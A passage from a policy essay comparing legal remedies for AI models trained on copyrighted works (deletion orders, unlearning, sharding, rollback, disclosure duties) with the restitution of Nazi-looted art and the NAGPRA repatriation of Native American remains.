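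Copyright owners have asked courts to go much further. The photo agency Getty Images sought the destruction of every version of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures without permission. The New York Times and the publisher Ziff Davis made similar requests about OpenAI's models, according to Mukherjee and Chang's *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026). Getty has since dropped the Delaware suit containing its request and refiled in California, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. In *Position*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) cite Everalbum as a precedent for remedies that apply to the model itself. The settlement between authors and Anthropic provides for the destruction of pirated files, not of models.

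The US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies, along with moulds and other articles for making them. A court's power to order a model deleted under the Act therefore depends largely on whether the model's weights are a copy of any copyrighted work.

### London and Munich on what the weights contain

Getty also sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London in 2023. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains that Getty dropped its claim about the training itself for jurisdictional reasons. Getty relied on a rule against importing an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom, under which an article can infringe if making it in Britain would have breached copyright. It argued that the model's weights were an infringing copy from the start because nobody could have made them without copying its photographs.

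In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that Stability's model weights were an infringing copy, calling it "entirely misconceived" in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). She reasoned that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and the weights had never contained or stored one. Stability had copied pictures onto its computers during development, but those copies did not become part of the weights. Getty had itself accepted that the weights do not store its pictures, according to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

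The judge's other findings helped Getty. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that there was evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works, that downloads of the weights by people in Britain counted as importation, and that Stability would have had reason to know if the weights had been an infringing copy. The copyright claim therefore failed on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty won permission to appeal on that point in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

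One week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. GEMA had sued OpenAI a year earlier over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT returned the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts, and the court considered them too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It concluded that the lyrics were present in the model's weights, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the weights only express probabilities. It held that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because memorising a song goes beyond extracting information from it. The court granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure and damages. OpenAI said it would appeal.

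These rulings conflict less than their results suggest. A compressed music file consists of numbers that look nothing like a song, but it is still a copy because a machine can recover the song from it. GEMA could show that the lyrics were recoverable from the model, while Getty had conceded that the model in its case did not contain its photographs. Utsunomiya and colleagues go further and treat weights as copies whenever some technical method could recover the work, even if the developer's filters block it. They rely on a 1998 US ruling that data files for a video game infringed because they determined what the game's software displayed. Those files described particular game levels exactly, though, and weights do that only for works the model has memorised.

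The Munich view therefore supports a narrower remedy than Getty wanted in Delaware. If the infringing copy is nine sets of lyrics, the developer has to remove the lyrics, and has to destroy the model only if it cannot remove them any other way.

### How much models memorise

Models memorise their training data very unevenly. Stable Diffusion learned from some two billion pictures, but its weights take up only a few gigabytes, or a byte or two for each picture, so it cannot have kept them all. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in its training data, giving the model each picture's caption 500 times and looking for near-identical results. They recovered about a hundred pictures.

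Language models can retain much more of a few works than of others. In a 2025 study, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released the year before. For 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, the model could, more often than not, reproduce the next 50 or so tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta, the share was 0.13 per cent.

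The difference probably reflects how often a text, or quotations from it, appears online. This is an awkward basis for a remedy because the most famous authors can show that a model contains their work, while a lesser-known novelist or illustrator usually cannot, even though the developer used their work in the same way. Museum claims work the other way round, because a unique object is easier to recognise and trace than a mass-produced one.

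Museums could return the Benin Bronzes whole without tracing the brass manillas that went into them, because soldiers had taken the finished objects. In AI training, the claimants' works are the raw material, like the brass, and the developer made the finished object. Most of these works are as hard to trace in the model as the manillas are in the bronzes. No part of the model corresponds to one drawing, so there is no part to return.

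### Removing one work exactly

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against thinking of this as deleting a record from a database. A developer can delete a file from the training data but cannot find and cut out its effect on the weights. The sure way is to remove the file and train a new model on the rest. Doing this for each request is usually too expensive for a large model, and Achille and colleagues add that the new model may behave differently enough to break software that relied on the old one.

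Sharded training reduces the computation needed for exact removal. The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. The system answers a user's request by averaging the sub-models' answers or taking a vote among them. If an author later withdraws a book, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains that sub-model on the remaining data. The other sub-models were never trained on the book, so they can stay as they are.

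How much retraining this saves depends on how many works leave at once. Suppose that there are S parts and that k works are to go, each of them in a random part. The chance that a particular part contains none of these works is (1 − 1/S)^k, and the part needs retraining unless it contains none. Over all the parts, the expected number to retrain is

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

If a model is trained in 20 parts, withdrawing one work means retraining one part, or 5 per cent of the full job. Withdrawing ten works means retraining about eight parts, or 40 per cent, because some of the ten are likely to share a part. Withdrawing a hundred means retraining an average of 19.9 parts, nearly the whole model. The method therefore saves most of the retraining when one author withdraws one book, but almost none in a class action covering many works.

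Splitting the training data into more, smaller parts would reduce the retraining needed for each deletion, but each sub-model would learn from less data and perform worse, and the developer would have to store and run all of them. Achille and colleagues describe experiments in which methods of this kind cut the computation needed for a deletion to as little as 0.3 per cent of that for full retraining, but with more errors. Those experiments tested image classification, which is much easier than generating text or images.

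The developer could instead put everything from one publisher in one part and, if the publisher withdrew, drop that part's sub-model with almost no work. This would come closest to a museum loan, in which the borrower can give back exactly what it borrowed. But a sub-model trained on only one newspaper's articles learns that newspaper's habits, and combining many such models gives a much worse result than training on everything together. Much of a generative model's quality comes from mixing works together in training, which also makes it impossible to give a work back.

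The developer has to divide the data before training. For a model already trained in the ordinary way, the options are full retraining or an approximation of it.

### Why approximate unlearning falls short

Approximate methods adjust the finished model's weights to try to bring it close to the model that training without the work would have produced. One approach estimates how much the work changed each weight and reverses that change. Achille and colleagues report that such estimates fail on large networks because training is too complex. Another approach trains the model a little further so that it gives the unwanted passages a low probability. In 2023, two Microsoft researchers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, tried to make a language model forget Harry Potter by training it on text that replaced the books' distinctive terms with generic ones. When Aengus Lynch and colleagues later tested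 the model, it answered questions on the books about as well as it had before that training.

Some approximate methods have mathematical guarantees, but Bogen and colleagues point out that these are probabilistic and depend on specific assumptions, and that almost all of them concern models that sort things into categories. A claimant would therefore be accepting the developer's calculation of the probability that the work is gone.

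Bogen and colleagues also separate two aims that are both called "unlearning". Removal eliminates the influence of training data on the weights, while suppression limits what the model produces. Removal does not guarantee suppression. If a developer removed every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and retrained from scratch, the model might still draw something very like him by combining what it learned from other data. Greg Rutkowski would have the same difficulty, because removing all his paintings would leave other people's imitations in the data, perhaps with his name in the captions.

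Suppressing copies in a model's output does not remove what the model learned from the data either. Developers often add a filter that blocks close copies, which probably satisfies many claimants whose complaint is about copies. But the weights stay the same, and the developer continues to benefit from them.

### What the developer keeps

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a developer remains liable even if unlearning makes its model behave exactly like one that never saw the disputed works, because the infringement was complete when the developer copied them. Similarly, someone who returns stolen property may get a lighter sentence but has still stolen it.

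This seems right about liability for past copying if the copying was unlawful, which the paper assumes but US courts have not settled. Its implications for the remedy are less clear. Returning a painting does not undo its theft either, but heirs usually just ask for the painting back.

The paper's second argument, about what the developer has gained, matters more for claimants. A developer that takes works without a licence saves the cost of buying them and reaches the market sooner. If it then deletes the files, it keeps the model, the customers and the time it saved. The paper calls this a head start, a term from trade secrets law, and cites a 1990 US case in which a court accepted that an injunction could cancel such an advantage. If the only consequence of being caught is deletion, taking the works first is the sensible business decision. The order against Everalbum was stronger because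 it covered models as well as files, but the company still kept its place in the market.

Utsunomiya and colleagues propose rollback. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If a source turns out to be unlawful, the developer would return to the last checkpoint from before the model saw it and resume training on clean data. Nobody has to estimate how much the source influenced the model, because that checkpoint was trained without it.

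Rollback works well for material that came in late, such as a specialised collection used in a final round of training. It saves much less on the main run, where developers usually shuffle the data. If k works each appear once at random moments, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through, and the developer has to repeat the training from that point. That means repeating half of the training for one work, 91 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. Sharding with 20 parts would reduce the figure for ten works to 40 per cent. A developer that expected claims could hold back doubtful material until the end, but if it knew which material was doubtful, it could also have asked for permission.

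Mukherjee and Chang would leave the model alone in most cases and target the advantage the developer gained by appropriating the data. One of their remedies is a ban on using the model for as long as it would have taken to develop it lawfully. If buying licences and training on licensed data would have taken a year, the developer could not use the model for a year. They borrow this from a 1965 trade-secrets ruling in which a US appeals court upheld a ban that lasted only as long as independent development would have taken. If a permanent ban would be disproportionate, they suggest a continuing royalty on future use of the model, in addition to damages or profits for past use. Under US copyright law, the infringer has to show which part of its profit came from sources other than the infringement, which would spare claimants an almost impossible calculation. They reserve destruction for exceptional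 cases, such as wilful and continued infringement or a model from which the disputed material cannot be removed.

Because companies replace their models quickly, a temporary ban is more useful than a deletion order, but only if it comes early. Getty waited nearly three years for a judgment on versions of Stable Diffusion that Stability had already replaced. An order to delete a retired model does the developer no harm. A continuing royalty also loses its effect when the model is replaced, unless it covers later models.

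### Proportionality and the other works in the model

The main objection to deletion is that one claimant's share of a large model is tiny. The model also reflects works in the public domain, works under licence and works whose authors do not mind, along with the developer's own engineering. In privacy law, some researchers read the EU's right to erasure as covering models as well as files. Bogen and colleagues consider this reading extreme because one person's request could then wipe out a model trained on data from thousands of others. The same objection applies to a claim by an illustrator with forty drawings in a dataset of billions.

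Deletion would do little for the illustrator, just as destroying the cake in Goetze's comparison would not return the grain to the farmer. The illustrator would gain bargaining power, because a developer facing the loss of its model would pay far more than the drawings were worth. US courts try to prevent this by requiring a claimant who wants a permanent injunction to show, among other things, that money would not be adequate compensation and that the order would not harm the public interest.

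However, the argument that one work contributes little to a model could be used against every individual claim, even when the works together contributed a great deal. Removing any single novel would leave a language model practically the same, but removing all the novels would make it noticeably worse at writing fiction. Achille and colleagues discuss differential privacy, a training method that guarantees that any one work has almost no effect. The developer adds noise during training so that nobody could tell whether the model had seen a particular artist's work. They regard this as close to ideal for individual claims, because there is almost nothing left to remove, but it does not cover large groups of data in the same way. It would also give little comfort to an artist who objected to being used at all.

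The size of the remedy should therefore depend on what the claimants contributed together. For a large group, a head-start ban can be sensible, because licensing a whole library takes a long time. For one illustrator, the same kind of ban would last seconds, so the realistic remedy is money or excluding their work from future training.

Deletion makes more sense when a model is small, comes largely from wrongly obtained data and keeps doing harm as long as it runs. Everalbum's face recognition fitted that description reasonably well. Licensing the photos afterwards could not have satisfied many users of its Ever app, who would never have agreed to train face recognition at any price. A community whose sacred songs had been used to train a music generator could make the same argument, and its case for deletion would be strong even if the songs were a small part of the data. The objection based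 on the other works in the training data would still apply, but the community would want the use of its songs to stop, which a royalty would not achieve.

For large models, waiting for the next training run would be cheaper. Bogen and colleagues mention that developers could collect deletion requests and deal with them together whenever they retrain. Since companies regularly train new models, a court could order a developer to leave the disputed works out of the next one and retire the current one by a fixed date. The claimant would have to wait, perhaps for a year, but the developer would lose little beyond a model it was about to replace.

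Deleting a model may not end a work's effects, because developers increasingly train new models on text that earlier models produced. Mukherjee and Chang propose that once a court has found that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it should presume that any model derived mainly from the first model's output or weights is also tainted. The developer could rebut the presumption with records that show a clean origin, or by proving that it had rebuilt the model or purged it effectively. The burden of proof would fall on the party that has the records, unlike in Like Company's case against Google.

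## Tracing origins: the Gurlitt collection and the US law on Native American remains

No remedy can start until someone establishes what the holder has and where it came from. British records of the 1897 attack show much of this for the Benin Bronzes, but most claimants have nothing comparable. A family that lost a painting in 1938 may not know which museum, or even which country, it is in.

Germany and the United States have each run a large search of this kind. Germany paid experts to investigate a single hoard of art that officials found in a Munich flat in 2012. A 1990 US law requires museums and federal agencies to list the Native American remains they hold and consult tribes about them. The German experts put far more work into each object, but the US law has led to far more offers of return.

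### How researchers trace a painting

Provenance researchers studying European art look hardest at the years from 1933 to 1945. If a painting belonged to a Jewish collector in Berlin in 1930 and to a Swiss dealer in 1950, the collector may have sold it freely before the Nazis came to power, or the Gestapo may have taken it.

The search usually starts with the object. Dealers, shippers and exhibition organisers stuck labels on the backs of frames and canvases, and Nazi looting agencies marked works with inventory codes. A number on a label may match an entry in a dealer's ledger that gives the seller, the buyer and the price. Auction catalogues can fill gaps, particularly copies in which someone at the sale noted who bought what. Researchers then compare what they find with the lists of lost property that families drew up after the war, and with the asset declarations that the Nazi state forced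 Jews to file from 1938.

Sometimes a single physical detail identifies a work's former owner. The Munich flat contained a portrait of a seated young woman by the nineteenth-century French painter Thomas Couture. Georges Mandel, a Jewish politician whom French militiamen murdered in 1944, had owned a Couture portrait, and his partner reported after the war that its canvas had a small repaired hole. Researchers found the repair, and the German government returned the painting to Mandel's family in January 2019.

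More often, researchers can't find enough documents to trace a work's origins. For many works in the Munich hoard, Berliner Festspiele's *Bestandsaufnahme Gurlitt* attributes this to the loss of conclusive papers or to dealers covering their tracks. Much of the hoard was on paper, and prints are even harder to trace. An artist may have made fifty impressions of one etching, so a family's list that mentions the etching does not show which impression the family owned.

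### The Gurlitt collection

The flat belonged to Cornelius Gurlitt, whose father Hildebrand had dealt in art for the Nazi regime. Officials confiscated some 1,200 works there during a tax investigation in 2012, and a later find at Gurlitt's house in Salzburg raised the total to about 1,600, according to Kunstmuseum Bern's *The Gurlitt Art Trove*. The authorities kept the discovery secret until a German magazine revealed it in November 2013, so for more than a year, families who might have recognised a picture did not know it had been found.

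Gurlitt could probably have kept everything. The Washington Principles are aimed at public collections, and the German time limit for recovering stolen property had expired decades earlier. In April 2014 he nevertheless agreed to let government experts research the works and to return any the Nazis had looted. He died a month later and left the collection to the Kunstmuseum Bern in Switzerland. The museum and Germany agreed that the research would take place in Germany and that the museum would contribute to it, according to Swissinfo's *Research formally ended into controversial Nazi art collection*.

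When a German task force reported in January 2016, after two years' work, it had ruled out looting for 507 of the Munich works and finished its research on only 13 (Swissinfo, *More work needed on Gurlitt art trove, says task force*). Research on 162 works pointed to looting, but the task force had proved it for only five (Hickley, 2016, *Gurlitt task force wraps up with 'meager' results*). The German Lost Art Foundation took over and ended its research in 2020. By then investigators had identified 14 looted works and returned 13 (DW, *Gurlitt trove*). The last, a drawing by Carl Spitzweg, went to its owner's heirs in January 2021.

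The German government funded the investigation, which left about 1,000 works in what Campbell calls a grey area (*Gurlitt Trove Research Ends*). The project's head, Gilbert Lupfer, said, "Whatever research was possible, we have exhausted it."

The 14 works are less than 1 per cent of the collection. One explanation is that the Nazis took relatively few of the works from private owners. The Gurlitt family had owned or commissioned about 300 of them before 1933, and many others came from German museums, from which the regime removed modern art it called "degenerate". But the task force suspected looting in more than ten times as many cases as the researchers proved, so missing documents must explain part of the low figure. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 unresolved works belonged to families who would have a good claim.

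DW's *Germany returns Nazi-looted art from Gurlitt trove* reports that heirs and activists complained the process was too slow, while others attributed the small number of returns to the painstaking work of establishing who had owned each piece. Both points are fair, but working faster would not have helped much with the 1,000 unresolved works, because the researchers had run out of evidence. Only a different rule about what to do without evidence could have changed the outcome.

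Bern adopted such a rule, though a cautious one. It sorted the works with a colour code that kunstdatenbank.at's *News on the Gurlitt estate* describes as a traffic light for suspicion of looting. In December 2021 the museum announced that it would give up 29 suspect works and keep close to 1,100 (McGivern, 2021, *Swiss museum to part with 29 works from Gurlitt trove*). Broadly, it kept works with gaps in their history unless something else about them was suspicious. Two of the 29 were watercolours by Otto Dix, which the museum transferred jointly to the heirs of two Jewish collectors. This spared the families a dispute over who had the better claim, which the evidence might never have settled.

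The museum's decision did not by itself identify the owners of the other 27. The Federal Art Administration cares for the works that stayed in Germany after Bern made its selection, and continues to research them. It returns a work if looting is proven or highly probable, according to Proveana's *The Gurlitt art trove*.

### Germany's new tribunal for looted art

Families in dispute with a German museum used to go to an Advisory Commission, which the government set up in 2003. According to Worldcrunch, the commission could take a case only if the museum agreed, and it could only make recommendations. It resolved 26 cases in 22 years, according to Particle's news digest *Germany Launches Binding Arbitration for Nazi-Looted Art Cases on Dec. 1*. In one of its last cases, the heirs of the Graetz family claimed an Expressionist painting from a German gallery. LatestLY reported that the gallery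 said for a long time that it was researching the painting's origins, while the family commissioned its own research.

On 1 December 2025 an arbitration tribunal with 36 judges replaced the commission. Survivors and heirs can bring enforceable claims against public holders for the first time, according to Weller (2026) in the legal journal *JUSTICE*. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) explains that the tribunal's decisions are binding and that heirs can start a case alone if the holder has made a standing offer to arbitrate. Otherwise they need the holder's consent. Federal and state museums have accepted the tribunal, but Particle reports that fewer than 50 of about 11,000 municipalities have done so. Most municipalities have no art museum, so the share matters less than whether cities with important collections have accepted it.

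The tribunal's rules on proof help claimants by including presumptions in their favour and admitting circumstantial evidence. For some facts, including whether the family owned the work when it was lost, claimants need only show that something is more likely than not, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Germany's Lost Art Arbitration*. Suppose that 100 families each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a painting. If the tribunal demanded near certainty, all 100 would lose, about 60 of them wrongly. If it required only that a claim be more likely than not, all 100 would win, about 40 of them wrongly. With the same evidence, the choice of rule decides whether families or museums lose when documents are missing.

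Presumptions address a different problem, which is that surviving documents can be misleading. A receipt from 1938 may appear to record an ordinary sale when the Jewish collector was selling to pay for an escape. Under the Western Allies' laws in occupied Germany, courts generally presumed that persecution had caused such a sale unless the current holder showed otherwise.

Critics say the new rules weaken this protection. According to Particle, claimants must prove persecution in each case, including for sales abroad, and lawyers warn that this shifts the burden onto heirs. Wolters Kluwer's account is more favourable, but the two can both be right, since heirs may now find it easier to show that the family owned a picture but harder to show that persecution made them sell it. Critics also object that a case can proceed only if all the heirs are identified and take part, which may be impossible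 for a family that scattered across several continents. The procedure is free, but each side pays its own costs. Willi Korte, an investigator who works for the estate of the Jewish dealer Max Stern, said many claimants hope the tribunal will keep to the Washington Principles. Concordia University (2026), one of the estate's beneficiaries, reported growing concern that the new process will favour museums.

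The tribunal had announced no decisions by early 2026, according to the Austrian Kommission für Provenienzforschung's *Newsletter Network Nr 22* (2026). Its rules have still influenced at least one return. In December 2025 Bavaria agreed to return a painting of Saint Anne with the Virgin and Child to the heirs of Ernst Magnus, and its arts minister, Markus Blume, credited the tribunal's new criteria in a statement reproduced by Waess (2025). A year later, Hickley (2026) reports in *German government returns Dutch Old Master*, the German government returned a Dutch seascape that Ernst Lachmann had sold under duress and that buyers had acquired for Hitler's planned museum. These returns show that holders can act without a ruling, but a case that a museum contests will be a harder test. Weller notes that an official evaluation is due after three years or ten awards. At the old commission's pace,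 ten awards would take more than eight years.

### What the 1990 US law makes holders do

For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, archaeologists, army doctors, building crews and looters dug up Native American graves, and museums and universities stored what they found. The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990 (NAGPRA) gave tribes a legal right to ask for it back. The law covers human remains, objects from graves, sacred objects and "objects of cultural patrimony", which belong to a whole community and which no individual member could sell. Direct descendants, federally recognised tribes and Native Hawaiian organisations can make claims. Its duties apply to federal agencies and to museums and universities that receive federal money, except the Smithsonian, which has its own statute.

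Holders had to produce summaries by 1993 and inventories by 1995. A summary describes in general terms the sacred objects, objects of cultural patrimony, and grave objects that are no longer with the remains they were buried beside. The holder sends it to the tribes that might have a claim. An inventory lists human remains and the objects buried with them item by item, and the holder has to consult tribes while preparing it.

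For each set of remains, the holder also had to decide whether there was a "cultural affiliation", a connection between the dead person's community and a present-day tribe. If it found one, it published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and the tribe could ask for the remains after 30 days. Anyone can look up the inventories and notices in online databases. *NAGPRA Resources for Lineal Descendants, Indian Tribes, and NHOs* (Compton-Gore, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), a training session by the federal office that runs the programme, recommends the databases to tribes for finding material that a museum has overlooked.

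Heirs looking for a painting in Germany have never had a complete list of this kind, because the Washington Principles only ask governments to identify looted art. US holders' lists are also incomplete. In August 2022 the University of North Dakota announced that it had found more than 250 boxes of remains and belongings it had never reported. The university had not paid a penalty when ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, recorded the case.

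### The "culturally unidentifiable" category

The law left the decision on affiliation to the institution that would lose the remains. A museum that saw too little evidence could classify remains as "culturally unidentifiable" and keep them. From 2010, federal rules let tribes ask for such remains if they came from the tribes' land, but most stayed where they were.

By 2022, institutions had completed the process for 92 per cent of the remains they had linked to a tribe, according to the National Park Service's *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990*. A year later, holders still had the remains of 96,488 people, and had not linked 94 per cent of them (90,803) to any tribe. Museums usually gave up remains once they accepted that a tribe was connected to the dead, so the dispute was mostly about who decided whether a connection existed and how much evidence that required.

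The Illinois State Museum holds one of the largest collections of Native American remains. Many came from a burial mound that a chiropractor, Don Dickson, dug up in the 1920s and turned into a roadside attraction. The museum later closed the display but kept the remains, arguing that nobody could trace them to living people. By then, the US government had forced the tribes that had lived in Illinois into other states. Museums in such places could justify keeping remains by citing the lack of a connection to living people, although government policy had done much to break that connection.

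In February 2024 the museum announced that tribes could reclaim the remains of 1,325 people from a single site. ProPublica (2025) attributes the decision to museum leaders who already wanted a better record, a new state law that gave tribes more control over reburials and set up a fund to pay for them, and new federal rules that had taken effect the month before.

### The 2024 rules

The new rules took effect on 12 January 2024 and abolished the "culturally unidentifiable" category. They also gave more weight to geography and traditional knowledge in deciding affiliation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Repatriation of Native American Remains and Cultural Items*. A tribe's account of where its ancestors lived can now support a claim even if no excavation report connects a particular grave to the tribe. Compton-Gore and colleagues tell tribes that their traditional knowledge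 carries the same weight as an archaeological report.

The rules also require holders to obtain free, prior and informed consent before they exhibit remains or cultural items, give anyone access to them or allow research on them. Tribes therefore gain control over these uses while the museum still holds the remains or items. In a dispute over sacred or funerary objects, the museum has to prove a "right of possession", meaning that somebody with authority to give the object away did so voluntarily. Because this depends on the original acquisition, a museum that bought a sacred object in good faith in 1950 cannot rely on that purchase, unlike many buyers of stolen art, if a collector had taken the object without consent in 1890.

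Under the US rules, a transfer of custody does not count as repatriation, so a holder cannot satisfy the law with a loan. Tribes also do not have to tell the museum how they will care for what they receive. The rules thus exclude the conditions that opponents of returning the Benin bronzes have often wanted.

Holders have until January 2029 to consult tribes and publish notices for all the remains they have. The time limits for answering requests are also new, according to McKeown (2025) in *NAGPRA Questions*.

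### Returns and penalties so far

The National NAGPRA Program's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report* (2023) gives the most detailed official totals. By September 2023, institutions had reported the remains of 213,466 people and completed the process for 116,978 of them (about 55 per cent) and for more than two million objects buried with the dead. More recent figures are less detailed. Albuquerque Journal's *A turning point for Native American repatriation* (2025), an opinion column, puts the completed total at nearly 130,000 of 217,000 people by November 2025, or about 60 per cent.

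"Complete" means that an institution has published a notice, whether or not the remains have been returned. The programme has no full data on returns. Federal agencies have to report them, and had recorded 29,155 by September 2023, but museums do not. News reports often describe all the remains in published notices as "returned", which probably overstates the number that tribes have received. The count of remains still to be returned can also be too high. Hawaii's land department disputes its inclusion in ProPublica's database because it takes custody of remains only while it arranges their reburial, and Eyre (2026), a columnist for Honolulu Civil Beat, finds the objection convincing.

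Institutions cleared the remains of about 3,500 people a year on average over the first 33 years. ProPublica counted a record 18,000 in 2023 and more than 10,300 in 2024. The new rules took effect after the record year, so they cannot fully explain the increase. ProPublica had published an investigation of the delays in early 2023, museums could anticipate the rules, and senators were asking questions. To meet the 2029 deadline, institutions would have to clear more than 27,000 a year from November 2025, about 50% more than in the record year.

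The government has collected only $59,111 in penalties since 1990, from 12 institutions. The largest payment was a $13,500 settlement with the Bishop Museum in Honolulu. In several other cases, officials found a violation but decided no penalty was appropriate. The University of California, Berkeley settled two cases without paying. Eyre reports that Berkeley and Harvard each still hold about 5,000 sets of remains that tribes cannot yet claim. In *Repatriation Update* (2025), McKeown, who advises the association of tribal preservation officers, found that the Interior Department had completed no investigations since 2016 and had 73 allegations pending. At a meeting in September 2025, one participant asked McKeown why nobody could enforce a claim that had succeeded but had not led to a return.

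Publicity has put more pressure on holders than fines have. In June 2026 Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to 15 institutions, including Harvard and Berkeley, asking each to explain why it still had remains and what was preventing their return, according to Maui Now's *Schatz presses Museums and Universities to quickly return Native ancestral remains* (2026). Eyre reports that an earlier round of letters met less resistance than Schatz had expected, and that he would be willing to use subpoenas. This kind of pressure depends on one senator's continued interest and works best on universities that care about their reputation.

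### Cost, conflicts of interest and small tribes

Institutions often say they lack the money and staff to do this work, and the complaint has some basis. An official at the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs estimated that returning the hundreds of ancestors the bureau still held would cost several million dollars over three to five years. In early 2025 Arizona's governor proposed $7 million for a single museum that had yet to return the remains of 2,600 people. Museum staff, academics and tribal representatives who responded to a survey commonly named insufficient funding and staffing, but also a lack of institutional will (Milburn 2025, *NAGPRA Survey Results on "Investigating Barriers to NAGPRA Compliance"*).

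Cost is a better reason for public funding than for letting museums keep the remains. The federal programme has awarded more than $59 million in grants since 1994, about a thousand times what it has collected in penalties. Institutions have also paid to store, catalogue and study these collections for a century. The complaint about cost is stronger for small museums, because one full-time researcher may be a large expense for them, and without extra money they must meet the same fixed deadline as Harvard.

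A museum that decides whether it must give something up has a conflict of interest, but its staff know the collection best and have the records. A sensible arrangement therefore has the museum do the searching and somebody else judge the result. Bavaria has moved in this direction. In 2025 the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* accused the state's museums of concealing evidence of Nazi-looted art, and the director of the state paintings collection resigned. Markus Blume, Bavaria's arts minister, denied any intentional concealment. In July 2026 the Bavarian cabinet voted to move the assessment of claims from the museums to an independent team of eight provenance researchers, according to Apollo's *Bavaria votes to set up independent panel to assess claims* (2026). The US rules leave the decision with the museum but limit its discretion by specifying what evidence it must accept.

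The burden on tribes may be the hardest problem. More than 400 museums and 120 federal agency units held remains in 2023. A small tribe with one preservation officer may have to answer letters from dozens of them, travel to inspect collections and arrange reburials far from where its members now live. Rosita Worl, who served for 12 years on the committee that reviews disputes under the law, told the Senate that tribes spend a lot of time on the process, Native News Online reported. In 2023 the programme awarded grants to 28 museums but only 16 tribes, and the 21 grants for physical returns averaged about $13,000.

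The 2029 deadline could make this worse, because every museum will want consultations at once. Tribes working with Ohio History Connection, which had the remains of more than 7,900 people at the start of 2025, have asked it "not to rush this critical work", according to its spokesperson. The institution had been slow, returning fewer than 20 people's remains in about thirty years, but the tribes' request deserves weight regardless of who passes it on. A deadline should require museums to publish their lists and offer returns, and let each tribe decide when to collect.

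Some archaeologists worry that a lower standard of evidence will send remains to the wrong tribe. This will sometimes happen, but the usual alternative has been to leave the remains in storage, and tribes with overlapping histories can claim them jointly. Returning a painting to the wrong family is more serious, because the true owner's heirs may appear later and find that the other family has sold it.

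### When the documents run out

In the Gurlitt case, the government paid for the search, and the holder generally kept a work when the documents could not establish its origin. Until 2024, US museums did the searching and kept the remains they could not trace. Under the 2024 rules, museums still do the search, but missing documents are no longer a reason to keep the remains. This helps explain why an intensive German project returned 14 works, while the Illinois museum could offer to return the remains of almost a hundred times that many people in one notice.

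The two defaults partly reflect different facts. Hardly any of the Native American dead in museum storerooms are there because their relatives agreed to it, so a presumption against the museum will rarely be unfair. Gurlitt's collection mixed looted works with many that his family had acquired lawfully, so presuming that every work with a gap in its ownership record was loot would often have been wrong. That presumption also would not have shown which family had owned each looted work, whereas a grave's location usually narrows the possible claimants to a few tribes.

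An author who suspects that a developer trained on a particular book is in a weaker position than either group, because only the developer has a list of what it used, unless the dataset is public, as LAION-5B is. In its case against Google, Like Company ran into this difficulty. Laws that require developers to disclose their sources may eventually supply some of the missing information.

Searching would also take a developer much less work than it takes a museum. A program can compare a novel with billions of stored documents far faster than a researcher can decipher one dealer's ledger. The main exceptions are developers that deleted their files after training or kept no record of where they got them. If a lack of records protects developers, they have a reason not to keep any, much as dealers in Hildebrand Gurlitt's trade benefited from writing little down.

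A court or legislature could borrow the US law's approach to geography. If a work was available on a site that the developer's programs are known to have copied, the court would presume that the developer used it unless the developer's records showed otherwise. Some claimants would win wrongly, but the developer would lose money rather than an irreplaceable object, and it could avoid these mistakes by keeping a list of the works it used. The presumption should cover only whether the developer used the work. The claimant and the developer could still argue over how much that use was worth and whether the law allowed it.

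## Rules that make AI developers disclose training data

An EU law and a California law require AI developers to describe their training data, which gives some help to authors who want to know whether a developer trained on their books. The EU's rule has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. Neither requires a list of works, and the largest developers have published less than the EU's official form requires.

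### What the EU form requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty applies to any such model on the EU market, including free and open-source ones, and covers every stage of training. A company that adapts somebody else's model reports only the data it added. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the summary.

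The detail required depends on where the data came from. Providers must name and link to every public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data they used of a given type, such as text or images. For web pages they copied themselves, they must identify their crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content supplied. Small companies need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, providers only have to confirm that they have licences and tick the type of data. They describe other private collections in general terms unless the collections' names are already public.

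The Commission deliberately left out individual works, reasoning that the Act requires only a summary. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules, will not check whether a provider used a particular work. A domain list would show whether a developer had taken a lot of text from a pirate library, but an illustrator's portfolio site would rarely be big enough to appear. The Commission recommends that providers answer rights holders who ask about sites missing from the list, but providers may refuse.

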